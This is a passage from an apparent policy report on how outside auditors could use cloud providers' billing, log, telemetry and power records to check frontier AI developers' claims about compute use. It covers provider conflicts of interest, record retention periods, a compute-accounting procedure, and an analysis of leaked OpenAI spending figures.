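The providers' financial interest in Anthropic is much larger now than at the time of the FTC's study. Zinner reports that in spring 2026 Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and Amazon about $5 billion. Google also agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, and Amazon up to $15 billion, if Anthropic meets certain conditions. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion. Microsoft also remains OpenAI's largest investor, so it has a stake in both developers whose records it holds.

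Anthropic's agreements cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, although each investor can waive its cap. Amazon's cap has already prevented $6.2 billion of its older loans from converting into shares. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's latest valuation was $965 billion. At that valuation, a 12% stake would be worth about $116 billion, slightly more than the minimum Anthropic must pay Amazon for computing over ten years.

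*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites a gain of $12.3 billion that Amazon reported in a single quarter, mainly from its Anthropic stock. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average about $11 billion a year. A scandal that lowered Anthropic's value could therefore easily cost Amazon more as a shareholder than as a supplier, which gives Amazon a reason to withhold damaging records.

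The concern is that the providers' shares give them a motive to protect Anthropic. If the price falls, a shareholder without a vote loses as much as one with a vote. The shares give the providers little formal control, as Anthropic's "strategic business partners" hold most of its Class N stock, which carries no votes.

A provider can depend on a developer without owning any of it. Oracle reported $664 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of August (IntuitionLabs, *Oracle-OpenAI $300B Deal Explained*, 2025), and its $300 billion contract with OpenAI equals about 45% of that total. Smaller suppliers can be far more exposed, which gives them a strong reason not to offend their customer. Cape Fear Advisors calculate in *Adding It Up* (2026) that the commitment held by Nscale, a data-centre company, is 3,133 times its annual revenue.

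SpaceX has a different conflict of interest. It competes with Anthropic and might benefit if the public came to distrust its rival, but it also collects billions of dollars from Anthropic under agreements that either company will soon be able to cancel. An auditor couldn't easily predict whether these interests would bias SpaceX for or against Anthropic.

### Independence as auditors understand it

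Financial auditors face strict rules about such relationships. Under the US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 2-01, an auditor is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would doubt its ability to judge impartially. The Commission considers, among other things, whether a relationship gives the auditor a shared or conflicting interest with the client or requires it to check its own work. Any direct shareholding in the client normally disqualifies an auditor. The international ethics code for accountants requires safeguards when one publicly listed client supplies more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years in a row.

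Amazon, Google and Microsoft would clearly fail this test as auditors of Anthropic, and Microsoft would fail it for OpenAI. On the evidence here, Oracle has no disqualifying stake in OpenAI, but its reliance on one customer would raise the same worry as an accountant's reliance on one client's fees. SpaceX would fail because it is a competitor.

A cloud provider can supply records to an auditor without acting as the auditor itself, much as a bank tells an auditor how much money a company has in its account. The bank may have lent the company a lot of money, but its answer is still useful evidence because it comes from records the bank keeps for its own business. Someone without a stake can then interpret the records.

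Providers have good reasons to keep honest records. They record what they invoice as revenue in their published accounts, so their financial auditors test the systems that produce the invoices. In the United States, the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies must personally certify those accounts, and knowingly false entries can lead to prosecution. Hiding a large cluster would probably also require help from staff in billing, capacity planning and maintenance, whose records would all have to agree.

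Financial terms can also give the two sides a reason to check each other. According to Zinner, Amazon's additional $15 billion becomes available in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches computing-capacity milestones. Amazon would not want to overstate the capacity it had delivered, because it would then owe the money early, and Anthropic would object if Amazon understated it.

One gap in these protections comes from the minimum payments. If Anthropic spends less than its minimum with Google or Amazon, it generally has to pay the difference. Google's minimum averages about $16.5 billion a year. If it were the same every year, Anthropic would owe the same amount whether Google had metered $14 billion or $15 billion of use, so an undercount of $1 billion would cost Google nothing. The gap may not matter much in practice, since Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure rose by about 77%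 in the third quarter of 2026 and could well exceed the minimums.

A provider's accounts are also so large that its financial auditors could overlook misrecorded compute use. At Epoch AI's estimate of about $1.95 an hour for 2024, the 14 million H100-hours needed to reach California's threshold would cost $27 million, or 0.25% of what Anthropic must pay Amazon in an average year. Amazon's financial auditors look for errors large enough to mislead its shareholders, so they would have little reason to notice if Amazon had booked those hours to the wrong customer, and even less reason to care whether the customer had used them for training or inference.

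A provider could classify a developer's work much better if it had the developer's job logs, but Forlini reports that Anthropic warns investors its suppliers may "gain insight" into its business and use that insight to compete. The provider's records and the developer's logs should therefore both go to the outside auditor, so that neither company has to show its records to the other.

The auditor should also ask the provider for measurements rather than opinions. A provider can't easily distort the number of hours on an invoice that its customer has already paid, but it could much more easily slant a judgment about whether a month of network traffic "looked like" inference. A provider that holds $116 billion of the customer's shares should not make that judgment.

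## What the provider's records contain and how long they last

A provider's records range from contracts, which it keeps for years, to second-by-second readings from individual chips, which it may delete within weeks. The more detailed records are usually deleted sooner, so an auditor who waits too long may be able to check how much computing a developer rented, but not when the developer used it or for what kind of work.

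One small job can illustrate the whole range. To show customers how to reserve machines, AWS gives the example of a request for four "p5.48xlarge" machines for 48 hours. Each machine holds eight Nvidia H100s, so the reservation covers 32 accelerators and 1,536 accelerator-hours. If an AI developer made this reservation for 10 November, the records could include entries like these (the details are illustrative):

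| Record | Sample entry | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice | p5.48xlarge, 192 machine-hours, November | How much capacity the developer paid for |
| Reservation | Ordered 20 October; four machines in zone us-east-1a; 10 November 11:30 to 12 November 11:30; label "team: evals" | What the developer held, where, for how long, and when it ordered it |
| Management log | 10 November 11:42, user "jlee", command to start four machines | Who started the machines and when |
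| Network flow log | Machine 1 to an outside address, 12:00 to 12:01, 310 megabytes | Which machines exchanged data and how much |
| Accelerator telemetry | Machine 2, chip 5, 12:00:01: 97% busy, 71 gigabytes of memory in use, 655 watts | Whether the chip was working and how hard |
| Facility power | Rack 14, 12:00 to 12:05: 39 kilowatts on average | Whether the machines in the rack were working |

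### The provider's own records and the customer's logs

A provider keeps some of these records for its own use, to bill customers, plan capacity and repair machines. It also offers logs as a product, which customers can use to find out, for example, which employee deleted a server. The provider's software writes both kinds, but the customer often decides whether a product log runs, where it is stored and when to delete it. If such a log has no entry for a certain day, the customer may not have switched it on.

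In the example, the invoice, the reservation and the power readings are the provider's own records, and the flow log is normally the customer's. The management log has features of both. The provider writes it whether or not the customer wants it, but keeps it only for a fixed time, and any copy kept longer is in storage the customer controls. Chip telemetry can belong to either company, depending on whose software reads the chip.

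AWS's service terms of May 2026 use the term "Individualized Usage Data" for data about a customer's use of its services that AWS can tie to the customer's account. Amazon promises not to use this data to compete with the customer's products, although it may use information about how customers use its services to improve those services. The promise directly addresses Anthropic's worry that suppliers will learn from its usage. But a customer as large as Anthropic has probably negotiated its own terms, which an auditor would need to read.

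### Contracts, invoices and reservations

The contract shows what the provider promised, including the capacity, price and dates, and the invoice shows what it charged. AWS's *Line item details* lists the zone that hosted the machine among the fields on each line of a bill. According to Eightlake's *AWS Cost and Usage Report Documentation*, a guide to these bills, the charge for running a machine appears in hours and the charge for moving data in gigabytes. The hours are for a whole machine, so an analyst has to multiply them by the number of accelerators inside it. The 192 machine-hours in the example become 1,536 accelerator-hours.

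A customer cannot turn off invoicing or remove a charge by deleting the cluster that incurred it. Microsoft's *Understand Cost Management data* says that cost data for Azure, its cloud service, still includes machines the customer has stopped or deleted. Microsoft treats charges as estimates until it issues the invoice, and they can change until the fifth day after the billing period ends, so an auditor should wait until they are final.

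The three largest cloud providers keep billing records for years, but customers can see detailed figures for a much shorter time. Cost Explorer, Amazon's tool for analysing bills, shows daily figures for the previous 13 months. AWS's *Exploring more data for advanced cost analysis* explains that hourly figures go back only 14 days, and only if the customer has enabled them.

Losing the hourly and daily figures matters most for claims about timing. Suppose a developer's bill for a 30-day month comes to 1.44 million accelerator-hours. It could have used 2,000 chips all month or 20,000 chips for three days. If the developer had promised to pause training, the three-day burst would be much more suspicious than the steady use, but the monthly total is the same for both. Amazon may hold finer figures internally than its tool displays, and an auditor should ask for them.

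Reservation records preserve some of this timing. For Capacity Blocks, Amazon's product for reserving clusters in advance, AWS's *describe_capacity_blocks* lists the zone, the start and end dates, the current state and the date the customer created the reservation. The creation date is a small piece of evidence about the customer's intentions, on which the provider's other records contain very little. If a developer said it had postponed a training run due to start in November, a large reservation created in September would make the statement more believable. The absence of a reservation would prove little, because a developer with a multi-year contract for a whole cluster would not need one.

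Customers can also attach labels, called tags, to the machines they rent, usually to divide the bill among their own teams. A tag such as "team: evals" is normally the closest thing in a provider's records to a description of what a machine is used for. Under AWS's terms, tags do not count as the customer's content, and Amazon advises customers not to put confidential information in them.

The customer writes the tags, so they are still the developer's own account of its work. On Azure, however, each usage record carries the tags the machine had at the time, and Microsoft does not apply later tags to earlier records. If a developer relabelled a research cluster as "customer service" in December, November's usage records would keep the old label. An auditor could compare the old labels with the categories the developer later published.

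### Logs of management commands

Amazon, Microsoft and Google automatically log management commands, which create, change or delete something in a customer's account, such as a virtual machine or an employee's permissions. Customers cannot turn this logging off or edit the entries.

AWS's CloudTrail event history covers the past 90 days, according to *Working with CloudTrail event history*. Microsoft keeps entries in Azure's activity log for 90 days and then deletes them, according to *Activity log in Azure Monitor*. Google Cloud has two equivalent logs. The Admin Activity log records commands that users give, and the System Event log records changes that Google's systems make automatically, such as adding machines when demand rises. Google keeps both for 400 days, and customers cannot change that period.

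The log entries are good evidence of who did what and when. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, an entry normally includes the email address of the person or program that gave the command, and often the IP address it came from. On Azure, only the activity log records who created a machine, so by default Microsoft loses that information after 90 days. The charge for the machine stays in Microsoft's cost data for at least seven years.

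Customers can keep the entries for longer by copying them elsewhere. AWS's *ACCT.07 Deliver CloudTrail logs to a protected S3 bucket* tells customers to set up a "trail" that delivers log files to their own storage. Azure customers can keep exported entries for up to 12 years. These copies are less independent than the originals because they are in the developer's account, and the developer may be able to delete them. An auditor could compare the developer's copy with the provider's for the most recent 90 days. If the two matched exactly, the older part of the developer's copy would be somewhat more credible.

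Amazon's event history covers one account in one region at a time, and a search can filter on only one attribute besides the dates. A large developer may have hundreds of accounts, so the auditor first needs a list of them. The consolidated AWS bill would help, since it shows charges for every account in a customer's organisation.

Even a complete management log may contain little about a large cluster. A developer that rents 20,000 chips for a year may start the machines once and then use its own scheduling software to run thousands of jobs on them. The provider's log would include the commands that started the machines, but few entries for months afterward. The log is more informative about developers that start and stop machines for each job.

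Records of operations on the customer's data, such as reading a stored file, could reveal more, but they are off by default. If a developer keeps a new model's parameters in Amazon's storage service, a data log could record which account read the file and when, each time a cluster loads the model. An auditor checking Anthropic's promise to keep new models out of capabilities research for 14 days would find such a log far better evidence than an invoice. But AWS logs these events only if the customer adds them to a trail, for which AWS may charge extra, and an auditor can't recover events that weren't logged. Microsoft also leaves its equivalent off until the customer configures it, and Google does the same for every service except BigQuery, its data-analysis product.

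### Network traffic, chip readings and power

A network flow log lists which addresses exchanged data, when, and how many bytes they sent, but not the contents. On the large clouds, the customer normally decides whether to switch it on and where to store it. If the developer never switched it on, the provider may have little more than the number of gigabytes it billed for.

Flow logs also miss much of the traffic inside a training cluster, because accelerators exchange most of their data over dedicated links, such as Nvidia's NVLink and InfiniBand, that ordinary flow logs do not cover. Evidence about that traffic has to come from counters in the network equipment. In most arrangements the provider operates that equipment, so the tenant can't edit the counts.

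Telemetry from the chips is more detailed. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine standard measurements from Nvidia GPUs once a second: how busy the processor and the memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data moving in and out of the chip. None includes code, data or model parameters, and reading them did not measurably slow the job.

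The provider's own engineering policy determines how long these readings are kept. Monitoring systems commonly replace old readings with averages, which may be enough to find a faulty fan but can erase the patterns an analyst would use to recognise training.

If asked in advance, a provider could keep a year of raw telemetry for a small fraction of what it charges for the cluster, so storage costs would not be a good reason to delete it. At nine readings a second per chip, 100,000 chips produce about 78 billion readings a day. At four bytes per reading, a full year would take about 114 terabytes, or five large hard drives, before adding labels or compressing the data.

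Power meters are harder for a tenant to influence because they sit outside the machines, and the provider or the building's owner runs them. The tenant can change the reading only by changing how much work the machines do. Meters for a rack or a hall give less detail than chip telemetry, and in a shared hall they combine several customers' power use, but they are still a good check on whether a supposedly idle cluster was busy. Rahman and Tajdari cite an earlier study of the power that language models used across a fleet of Microsoft Azure machines, so at least one hyperscaler has collected such data in usable form. An electricity bill would last much longer but would probably give only a monthly total.

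### What providers collected in 2024

The best overview of what providers collect is still the one by Heim and colleagues, who interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024. They also read published privacy policies, including those of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and CoreWeave. Their findings fall into five categories:

| Category | Examples | Did providers collect it? | Could a customer disguise it? |
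|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information | Name, billing address, internet addresses, times of access | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing-related | Hardware requested, hours used | Yes | With great difficulty or not at all |
| Cluster level | Power draw, network traffic between nodes | Yes, to monitor the health of the service | To some extent, probably with slower performance |
| Node level | How busy the accelerators and their memory were | Some providers did | To some extent, probably with slower performance |
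| Workload level | Code, data, training settings | No | Providers normally could not inspect it |

Current documentation supports the table's billing category, and the providers' audit logs record times of access and internet addresses. But an auditor also needs to know how long records are kept, and which are the provider's own rather than logs that the customer controls. The table shows neither, and data that providers "already collect" may be gone after 90 days.

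Node-level data remains the least certain category. Heim and colleagues caution that collecting some of it could expose details of the customer's data, which gives providers a reason not to collect it. Google's privacy terms don't make clear how long it would be kept. Within 180 days, Google Cloud deletes or anonymises most of what it calls Service Data, which includes technical details of how customers use its services. But it defines Service Data as personal information, so the limit may not apply to machine readings such as chip temperature.

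### How the type of service changes what the provider sees

Providers see different things depending on what they rent out. With virtual machines, the provider knows when each machine starts and stops, and it can measure the traffic that passes through its systems. It may see less of the accelerators, because in a common arrangement the provider hands the whole chip to the customer's virtual machine. The driver that reads the chip's counters runs inside that machine, which the customer controls.

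A bare-metal server gives the tenant control of the main operating system. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that whoever has full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters on a GPU. Even an H100 has no built-in log that would reveal such tampering, so an auditor shouldn't treat readings that pass through the tenant's operating system as independent. The provider can still take readings from the network switches, the power meters and the management controller, a small separate computer on the server's circuit board that monitors the hardware.

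A company that runs its own data centre could interfere with all of these sources. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that monitoring such a company would require protections in the chip itself, to stop the company from turning off the readings or feeding in false ones. Google DeepMind would fall into this category because it uses its parent company's machines.

When a developer rents a dedicated cluster, the provider may assign the machines once and not schedule the jobs that run on them. Its provisioning record could then be a single line covering many months. Facility power readings become more useful, however, because they include no other customer's use. If the cluster fills a building, even the electricity company's meter measures only that developer's computing and the cooling for it.

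When a cloud company sells access to a developer's model, as Amazon does with Claude on Bedrock, it has to count each customer's requests or tokens in order to charge for them. These records could give an auditor a reliable figure for one part of the developer's customer use, but they would not cover work by the developer's own staff on machines it rents directly.

Confidential computing is designed to prevent the provider from reading a customer's model or prompts, even if an administrator has full control of the host. The processor and the accelerator encrypt data while a program is using it, with keys that the provider does not have. But Monfared and colleagues cite researchers who have broken Nvidia's version at low cost, and Nvidia says the system is not meant to withstand advanced physical attacks.

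Encryption of this kind would deprive an auditor of relatively little information, because providers do not normally inspect their customers' code and data. They would still know which machines the developer had, for how long, and how much power those machines drew. Monfared and colleagues note that Nvidia's mode does not guarantee a reliable account of the resources used, so the provider's outside measurements would still be needed. Heim and colleagues see a possible benefit in the same technology, which could eventually let a developer prove facts about a job without revealing its contents.

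Large developers seem to rent compute mainly in ways that let the provider see less. CoreWeave rents out bare-metal servers, and SpaceX named two whole facilities in its disclosure about Anthropic.

Amazon's standard products are far too small for such customers. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks now supports instant start times and extensions* (2024) capped reservations at 64 machines (1,024 of Amazon's Trainium chips) for up to six months. Anthropic would have needed hundreds of such reservations to cover the Indiana campus, and its minimum commitment to Amazon runs until 2036.

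The public knows the price and length of several of these contracts but much less about what they require the provider to log. The default settings in this section come from documentation for ordinary customers, and a negotiated contract could change them. It might limit what the provider may record about a sensitive customer, or require detailed metering because so much money is at stake. An auditor should therefore ask for the contract's terms on logging, monitoring and deletion before asking for any data.

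### Which records expire first

Where the providers publish a period, the records expire in this order:

| Record | Default period | Can the customer change it? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly cost figures in Amazon's Cost Explorer | 14 days, once enabled | It decides whether to enable them | AWS |
| Google's logs of access to data | 30 days, where the customer has switched them on | Yes, from 1 day to 10 years within a project | Google Cloud |
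| Management commands on Amazon's cloud | 90 days | No, but it can export a copy | AWS |
| Management commands on Azure | 90 days | No, but it can export a copy | Microsoft |
| Most of Google's Service Data | Up to 180 days | Partly, through its settings | Google Cloud |
| Daily cost figures in Cost Explorer | 13 months | It can enable monthly figures for up to 38 months | AWS's *Multi-year data at monthly granularity* |
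| Management commands on Google's cloud | 400 days | No | Google Cloud |
| Google's payment and billing records | Typically at least five years | No | Google Cloud |
| Azure cost and usage data | At least seven years | No | Microsoft |
| Amazon's invoices | Since the account opened | No | AWS |

Records of chip telemetry, traffic inside the cluster and facility power don't fit in this order because the provider sets their retention period by internal policy. An auditor should preserve them first, both because of this and because no other record can replace them. The developer's payments and the provider's accounts would help reconstruct a missing invoice, but nobody can retake past telemetry readings once the provider has averaged or deleted them.

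Logs of data access and network traffic come next, if the developer switched them on, followed by management commands on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. Reservations and detailed usage figures are less urgent, and final invoices can wait. A legal demand can sometimes make a provider keep records longer. Google, for example, keeps Service Data beyond its usual limit when a valid subpoena requires it. A developer that wants outsiders to be able to check its claims could export its own logs before they expire and ask its providers to keep the other records.

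Some of the relevant records are already disappearing. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026. By 5 December, the default management logs at Amazon and Microsoft no longer covered the first days of September, and the last September entries will expire on 29 December. For Anthropic's delay, the entries from 1 November will last until 30 January. An auditor who began in March would find no November entries in either cloud provider's default log.

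## Reconciling the provider's totals with the developer's account

An auditor who has the providers' records first uses them to estimate how much computation a customer used, a step that Heim and colleagues call "compute accounting". They treat the machines and hours that a customer rents as a budget, which the customer divides among its jobs. The auditor then compares this budget with what the developer says it did and looks for any computation left unexplained.

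### The procedure

1. **Fix the period and the unit.** The auditor needs dates that every company's records can match, such as a calendar quarter. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its "first quarter" runs from July to September. Hours should count in the month when the machines ran, even if the developer paid later. The safest unit is the accelerator-hour, with a separate total for each type of chip.
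2. **Collect a total from every provider.** The list should include any machines the developer owns, and each chip should count only once, even if one provider rents it from another.
3. **Convert the totals.** Machine-hours become accelerator-hours. If the developer uses several types of chip, or if the claim is about operations, the accelerator-hours then become operations. An hour on a chip that works two-thirds as fast as an H100 is worth 40 minutes on an H100.
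4. **Subtract the declared uses.** The developer states how many hours went to training, to customers and to internal use. It should do so before it learns what total the auditor has calculated, so that it can't adjust its figures to fit.
5. **Explain the remainder.** Some of it will be innocent, such as idle or broken machines. The auditor should decide in advance how large a remainder needs an explanation.

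The last two steps amount to one subtraction:

remainder = providers' total − training − customer service − internal use − idle time

A large positive remainder means that the developer has left some computing out of its account. A negative remainder means that the developer has declared more computing than the listed providers supplied, so the auditor's list is probably missing a provider. A remainder near zero means that the developer's categories add up to the right total, but the developer may still have put hours in the wrong category.

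### From accelerator-hours to operations

Some legal thresholds, including California's, count operations, so the auditor may need to convert. The formula for the maximum number of operations assumes that every chip works at its peak rate all the time. A realistic estimate needs one more term, utilisation, which is the share of the peak that the chips achieve:

operations = accelerators × peak rate × utilisation × seconds

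Heim and colleagues distinguish two ways to fill in this formula. A "theoretical" estimate takes the number of chips and the time from billing records and assumes a utilisation rate. Assuming 100% gives the upper bound. An "empirical" estimate, which can be much more precise, uses measurements such as the chips' own counts of instructions, the flow of data to and from their memory, or their power draw. An auditor who used power draw would have to calibrate the estimate for each type of chip, because power draw does not rise in proportion to the work done. Even a perfect count of operations gives only an upper bound for any single job, because some of the operations may have belonged to another job.

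The assumptions matter a great deal. Heim and colleagues say that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to reach 10²⁶ operations. They don't give a peak rate. The H100's peak for 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training, is 989 trillion operations per second, half its 8-bit peak. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds, so:

60,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.34 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶

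This is more than 1.5 times the threshold. At that peak rate, about 38,000 chips would reach the threshold in the same time, or 60,000 chips would reach it in 57 days. The difference hardly affects Heim and colleagues' argument that very few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model, but it would matter a lot to an auditor deciding whether a particular developer had crossed a legal threshold.

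The invoice for those chips would show 129.6 million accelerator-hours. Depending on the assumptions, the same invoice gives very different results:

| Peak rate per chip (operations per second) | Utilisation | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| 989 trillion (16-bit) | 20% | 0.9 × 10²⁶ |
| 989 trillion (16-bit) | 34% | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 989 trillion (16-bit) | 40% | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 989 trillion (16-bit) | 100% | 4.6 × 10²⁶ |
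| 1,979 trillion (8-bit) | 34% | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 1,979 trillion (8-bit) | 100% | 9.2 × 10²⁶ |

The highest figure is ten times the lowest, and the lowest falls below the threshold. An auditor with only the invoice should therefore report the figure that assumes 100% utilisation, as an upper bound. To say that the developer probably crossed the threshold, the auditor needs measured utilisation and the number format the job used.

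"Utilisation" is also ambiguous. Monitoring tools often report the share of time a chip was running anything at all, whereas the formula uses the share of its peak arithmetic that it achieved. A chip can be busy 97% of the time and still perform only 35% of the operations it could. An auditor who put 0.97 into the formula instead of 0.35 would overstate the total almost threefold.

When measuring internal use, it is usually better to leave the figure in accelerator-hours than to convert it to operations. Inference often achieves a much lower utilisation than training because the chips spend more time waiting for data from memory. Suppose that a developer spends half its accelerator-hours on training at 40% utilisation and half on inference at 10%, and that a fifth of the inference is for internal use. Internal use is then 10% of the accelerator-hours but only 4% of the operations. A developer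 that wanted its internal use to look small could truthfully report the 4%.

### An invented month

Imagine a developer that rents 100,000 accelerators for 30 days, or 72 million accelerator-hours. It declares that half went to training, 40% to customers and 10% to internal use. For simplicity, no machine was ever idle. The table compares its account with a month in which internal use was really twice as high:

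| Use | Declared hours | Hours if internal use was double |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 36.0 million | 36.0 million |
| Customer service | 28.8 million | 21.6 million |
| Internal use | 7.2 million | 14.4 million |
| Total | 72.0 million | 72.0 million |

If the developer had claimed a total of 60 million hours, the auditor would see from the invoices that the total was wrong and could ask about the 12-million-hour difference without estimating anything. But the two columns in the table have the same total, so the auditor cannot use the invoices to tell them apart.

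Suppose, generously, that telemetry separates training from inference perfectly, so the auditor knows that inference took 36 million hours. The auditor must still work out how many of those hours served customers. One way is to divide the number of tokens customers received by the number one accelerator produces in an hour. If customers received 57.6 trillion tokens and each accelerator produced 2 million an hour, customer service took 28.8 million hours, which matches the declared figure.

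The token count may be fairly reliable, at least for customers who pay by the token. The hourly output is much less certain because it depends on the size of the model, the length of the prompts and how many requests each machine handles at once. The developer also needs spare machines for the busiest times of day, and these bring the average down.

If the estimate of customer use could be wrong by 30% in either direction, the margin of error is 8.6 million hours, more than the 7.2 million that the developer declared as internal. The auditor could then not rule out any amount of internal use from zero to 15.8 million hours, which is more than twice what the developer declared.

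Whether an auditor can detect doubled internal use depends mainly on the ratio between the two kinds of inference:

error that could hide a doubling = declared internal use ÷ declared customer use

Here the ratio is 7.2 ÷ 28.8, or 25%. If internal use were only 2% of the total and customer service still 40%, a 5% error would be enough to hide a doubling of internal use. Larger misstatements are easier to find. If internal use had taken 40% of the computing, only 7.2 million hours would remain for customers, and each accelerator would have had to serve them four times as fast as the developer said.

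An auditor could narrow the error by measuring hourly output directly, for example by running the developer's public model on a few machines with a realistic mix of requests. Cloud companies that sell the same model on their own platforms could also help, because they may know how many machines produced the tokens they billed for. If such evidence reduced the error from 30% to 10%, the margin would shrink to 2.9 million hours, and an extra 7.2 million hours of internal use would be detectable.

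Free users' consumption is harder to check. The developer doesn't bill them, so its own logs may be the only record of how many tokens they used. At OpenAI, free users may account for almost half of all inference spending.

### The leaked Azure figures

The public has seen one rough attempt to compare a provider's figures with a developer's. In November 2025 the technology writer Ed Zitron, in *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, published quarterly figures from documents that he said he had viewed. They covered OpenAI's spending on inference at Microsoft Azure and the share of OpenAI's revenue that Microsoft received. Press reports put that share at 20%, so Zitron multiplied the payments by five to estimate OpenAI's revenue. Neither his cost figures nor his revenue estimates matched what the press had reported before:

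| Period | Azure inference, leaked | Cost reported earlier | Microsoft's revenue share, leaked | Revenue implied | Revenue reported earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.77 billion | $2 billion (inference) | $494 million | $2.47 billion | $3.7 billion |
| January to June 2025 | $5.02 billion | $2.5 billion (cost of revenue) | $455 million | $2.27 billion | $4.3 billion |
| January to September 2025 | $8.67 billion | – | $866 million | $4.33 billion | – |

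For the first half of 2025, the leaked cost was twice the reported cost, while the implied revenue was about half the reported revenue. Zitron wrote that he could not reconcile the figures. He said that the documents listed each amount under the quarter it belonged to, so a difference in payment dates would not explain the gap. Zitron had discussed the data with the *Financial Times*, and Microsoft and OpenAI both declined to comment to the newspaper.

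In June 2026, Zitron published better evidence, figures from OpenAI's audited accounts, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. He reported that the *Financial Times* had independently verified the documents. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) relays the newspaper's own figures, which match Zitron's on revenue and spending. The audited accounts were also a leak, since OpenAI's IPO filing was confidential.

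#### The missing revenue

OpenAI's revenue was $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025, according to the accounts. The earlier press reports were therefore right about 2024. Zitron was wrong when he wrote in November that he could see no path to $13 billion for 2025. His own estimates, which he had labelled "at least", were far below the real figures.

One likely reason is that the leaked payments were net amounts. The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Microsoft also passes on to OpenAI about 20% of its revenue from Bing and from selling OpenAI's models on Azure. The leaked payments were what remained after Microsoft subtracted this money, so multiplying them by five would understate OpenAI's revenue.

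Netting probably doesn't explain the whole gap, however. A 20% share of $4.3 billion would be $860 million, about $405 million more than the leaked payments for the first half of 2025. The audited accounts show that Microsoft paid OpenAI $303 million in the whole year, which would cover only about three-quarters of the gap even if it had all come in the first six months. The $303 million might, however, leave out sums the companies had already offset. The 20% rate could also be wrong. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) points out that neither company has publicly confirmed it.

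#### The extra inference

The cost discrepancy is more relevant to internal use, and the audited accounts explain less of it. Zitron had assumed that OpenAI's "cost of revenue" was its inference cost. Cost of revenue is the cost of delivering what a company sells, while a provider's figure for inference could also include inference for free users and for the developer's own research.

OpenAI's reported profit margins differ widely depending on which costs they include. Fortune (2025), relaying a report by The Information, put OpenAI's "compute margin" at 70% in October 2025, subtracting only the cost of running models for paying users. Sevilla and colleagues cite another reported margin of 33% for 2025, which implies that OpenAI spent about $8.8 billion running its models for all users. They put the cost of serving paying users at about $4.5 billion and free users at about $4 billion.

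The cost of serving free users could therefore explain much of the discrepancy, if OpenAI recorded it outside cost of revenue. Sevilla and colleagues suspect that OpenAI counted it as marketing. The Information had reported sales and marketing costs of only $300 million for 2024, but $2 billion for the first half of 2025. The audited figure for 2024 is $1.11 billion, which suggests that OpenAI changed what it counted as sales and marketing.

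This explanation runs into trouble with the Azure figures. Suppose that the whole $2 billion of marketing in the first half of 2025 was inference for free users. Adding it to the $2.5 billion cost of revenue gives $4.5 billion, still half a billion short of the leaked figure. The audited accounts are a stricter test because they divide OpenAI's 2025 expenses to Microsoft by category:

| Category in OpenAI's accounts | Expenses to Microsoft, 2025 |
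|---|---|
| Research and development | $10.59 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $6.05 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $0.53 billion |
| General and administrative | $0.04 billion |
| Total | $17.2 billion |

Only $0.53 billion of Microsoft's charges counted as sales and marketing, so the cost of serving free users that was recorded as marketing can account for at most that much of the leaked figure for 2025 inference spending on Azure. OpenAI may also have served free users on other companies' machines, but the Azure figure would not include that computing.

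The leaked figure for nine months of inference, $8.67 billion, is also more than the $6.62 billion Microsoft charged for the whole year outside research and development. If both leaks are accurate and use comparable prices, OpenAI must have recorded at least $2.05 billion of Azure inference as research and development. This minimum assumes no inference from October to December. If spending in those months equalled the previous quarter's $3.65 billion, the amount rises to $5.7 billion, more than half of what Microsoft charged OpenAI for research. It would be higher still if cost of revenue included Microsoft's revenue share, as Sevilla and colleagues say it normally would under accounting rules.

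Some of the $10.59 billion may well have paid for internal use, because the inference a company runs to develop its models would normally count as research and development. Zitron believed the sum was most likely the cost of training, which could still be true of most of it.

But other explanations fit the same numbers. OpenAI may have recorded some free-user inference as research. In the documents, "inference" may cover all the capacity reserved for it, including machines that stood idle or that researchers borrowed for training. The documents' figures may also be based on a higher price than OpenAI finally paid for the machines. Neither company has confirmed the leaked Azure figures or explained what they cover, and the audited accounts have no line for inference or internal use. The $2.05 billion is therefore worth asking OpenAI about, but it does not measure how much OpenAI used its own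 models.

Accelerator-hours would have made the comparison easier. Epoch AI uses a price of $1.50 to $3 for an H100-hour and takes about $2 as the general industry rate. At $2, the $5.02 billion for the first half of 2025 would buy 2.5 billion hours, enough to run about 578,000 H100s for the whole six months. The full price range gives 385,000 to 770,000 chips. Microsoft's invoices presumably list the actual hours, so an auditor who had them would not face this twofold uncertainty.

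Cash payments would be a worse guide to compute use than charges. The Decoder, again citing TechCrunch, says that OpenAI paid for much of its training with Microsoft credits but for most of its inference in cash. An auditor who added up bank transfers would miss much of the training and conclude that OpenAI used its compute mainly to serve customers.

### Computing at other providers

Even if Microsoft had confirmed every figure, its records could not have shown OpenAI's total spending on inference. About a fifth of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 ($1.45 billion of $7.5 billion) went to something other than Microsoft's services, and some of that could have been inference on another company's machines. Microsoft's records can therefore establish only a minimum for OpenAI's inference unless they are combined with records from every other provider OpenAI used.

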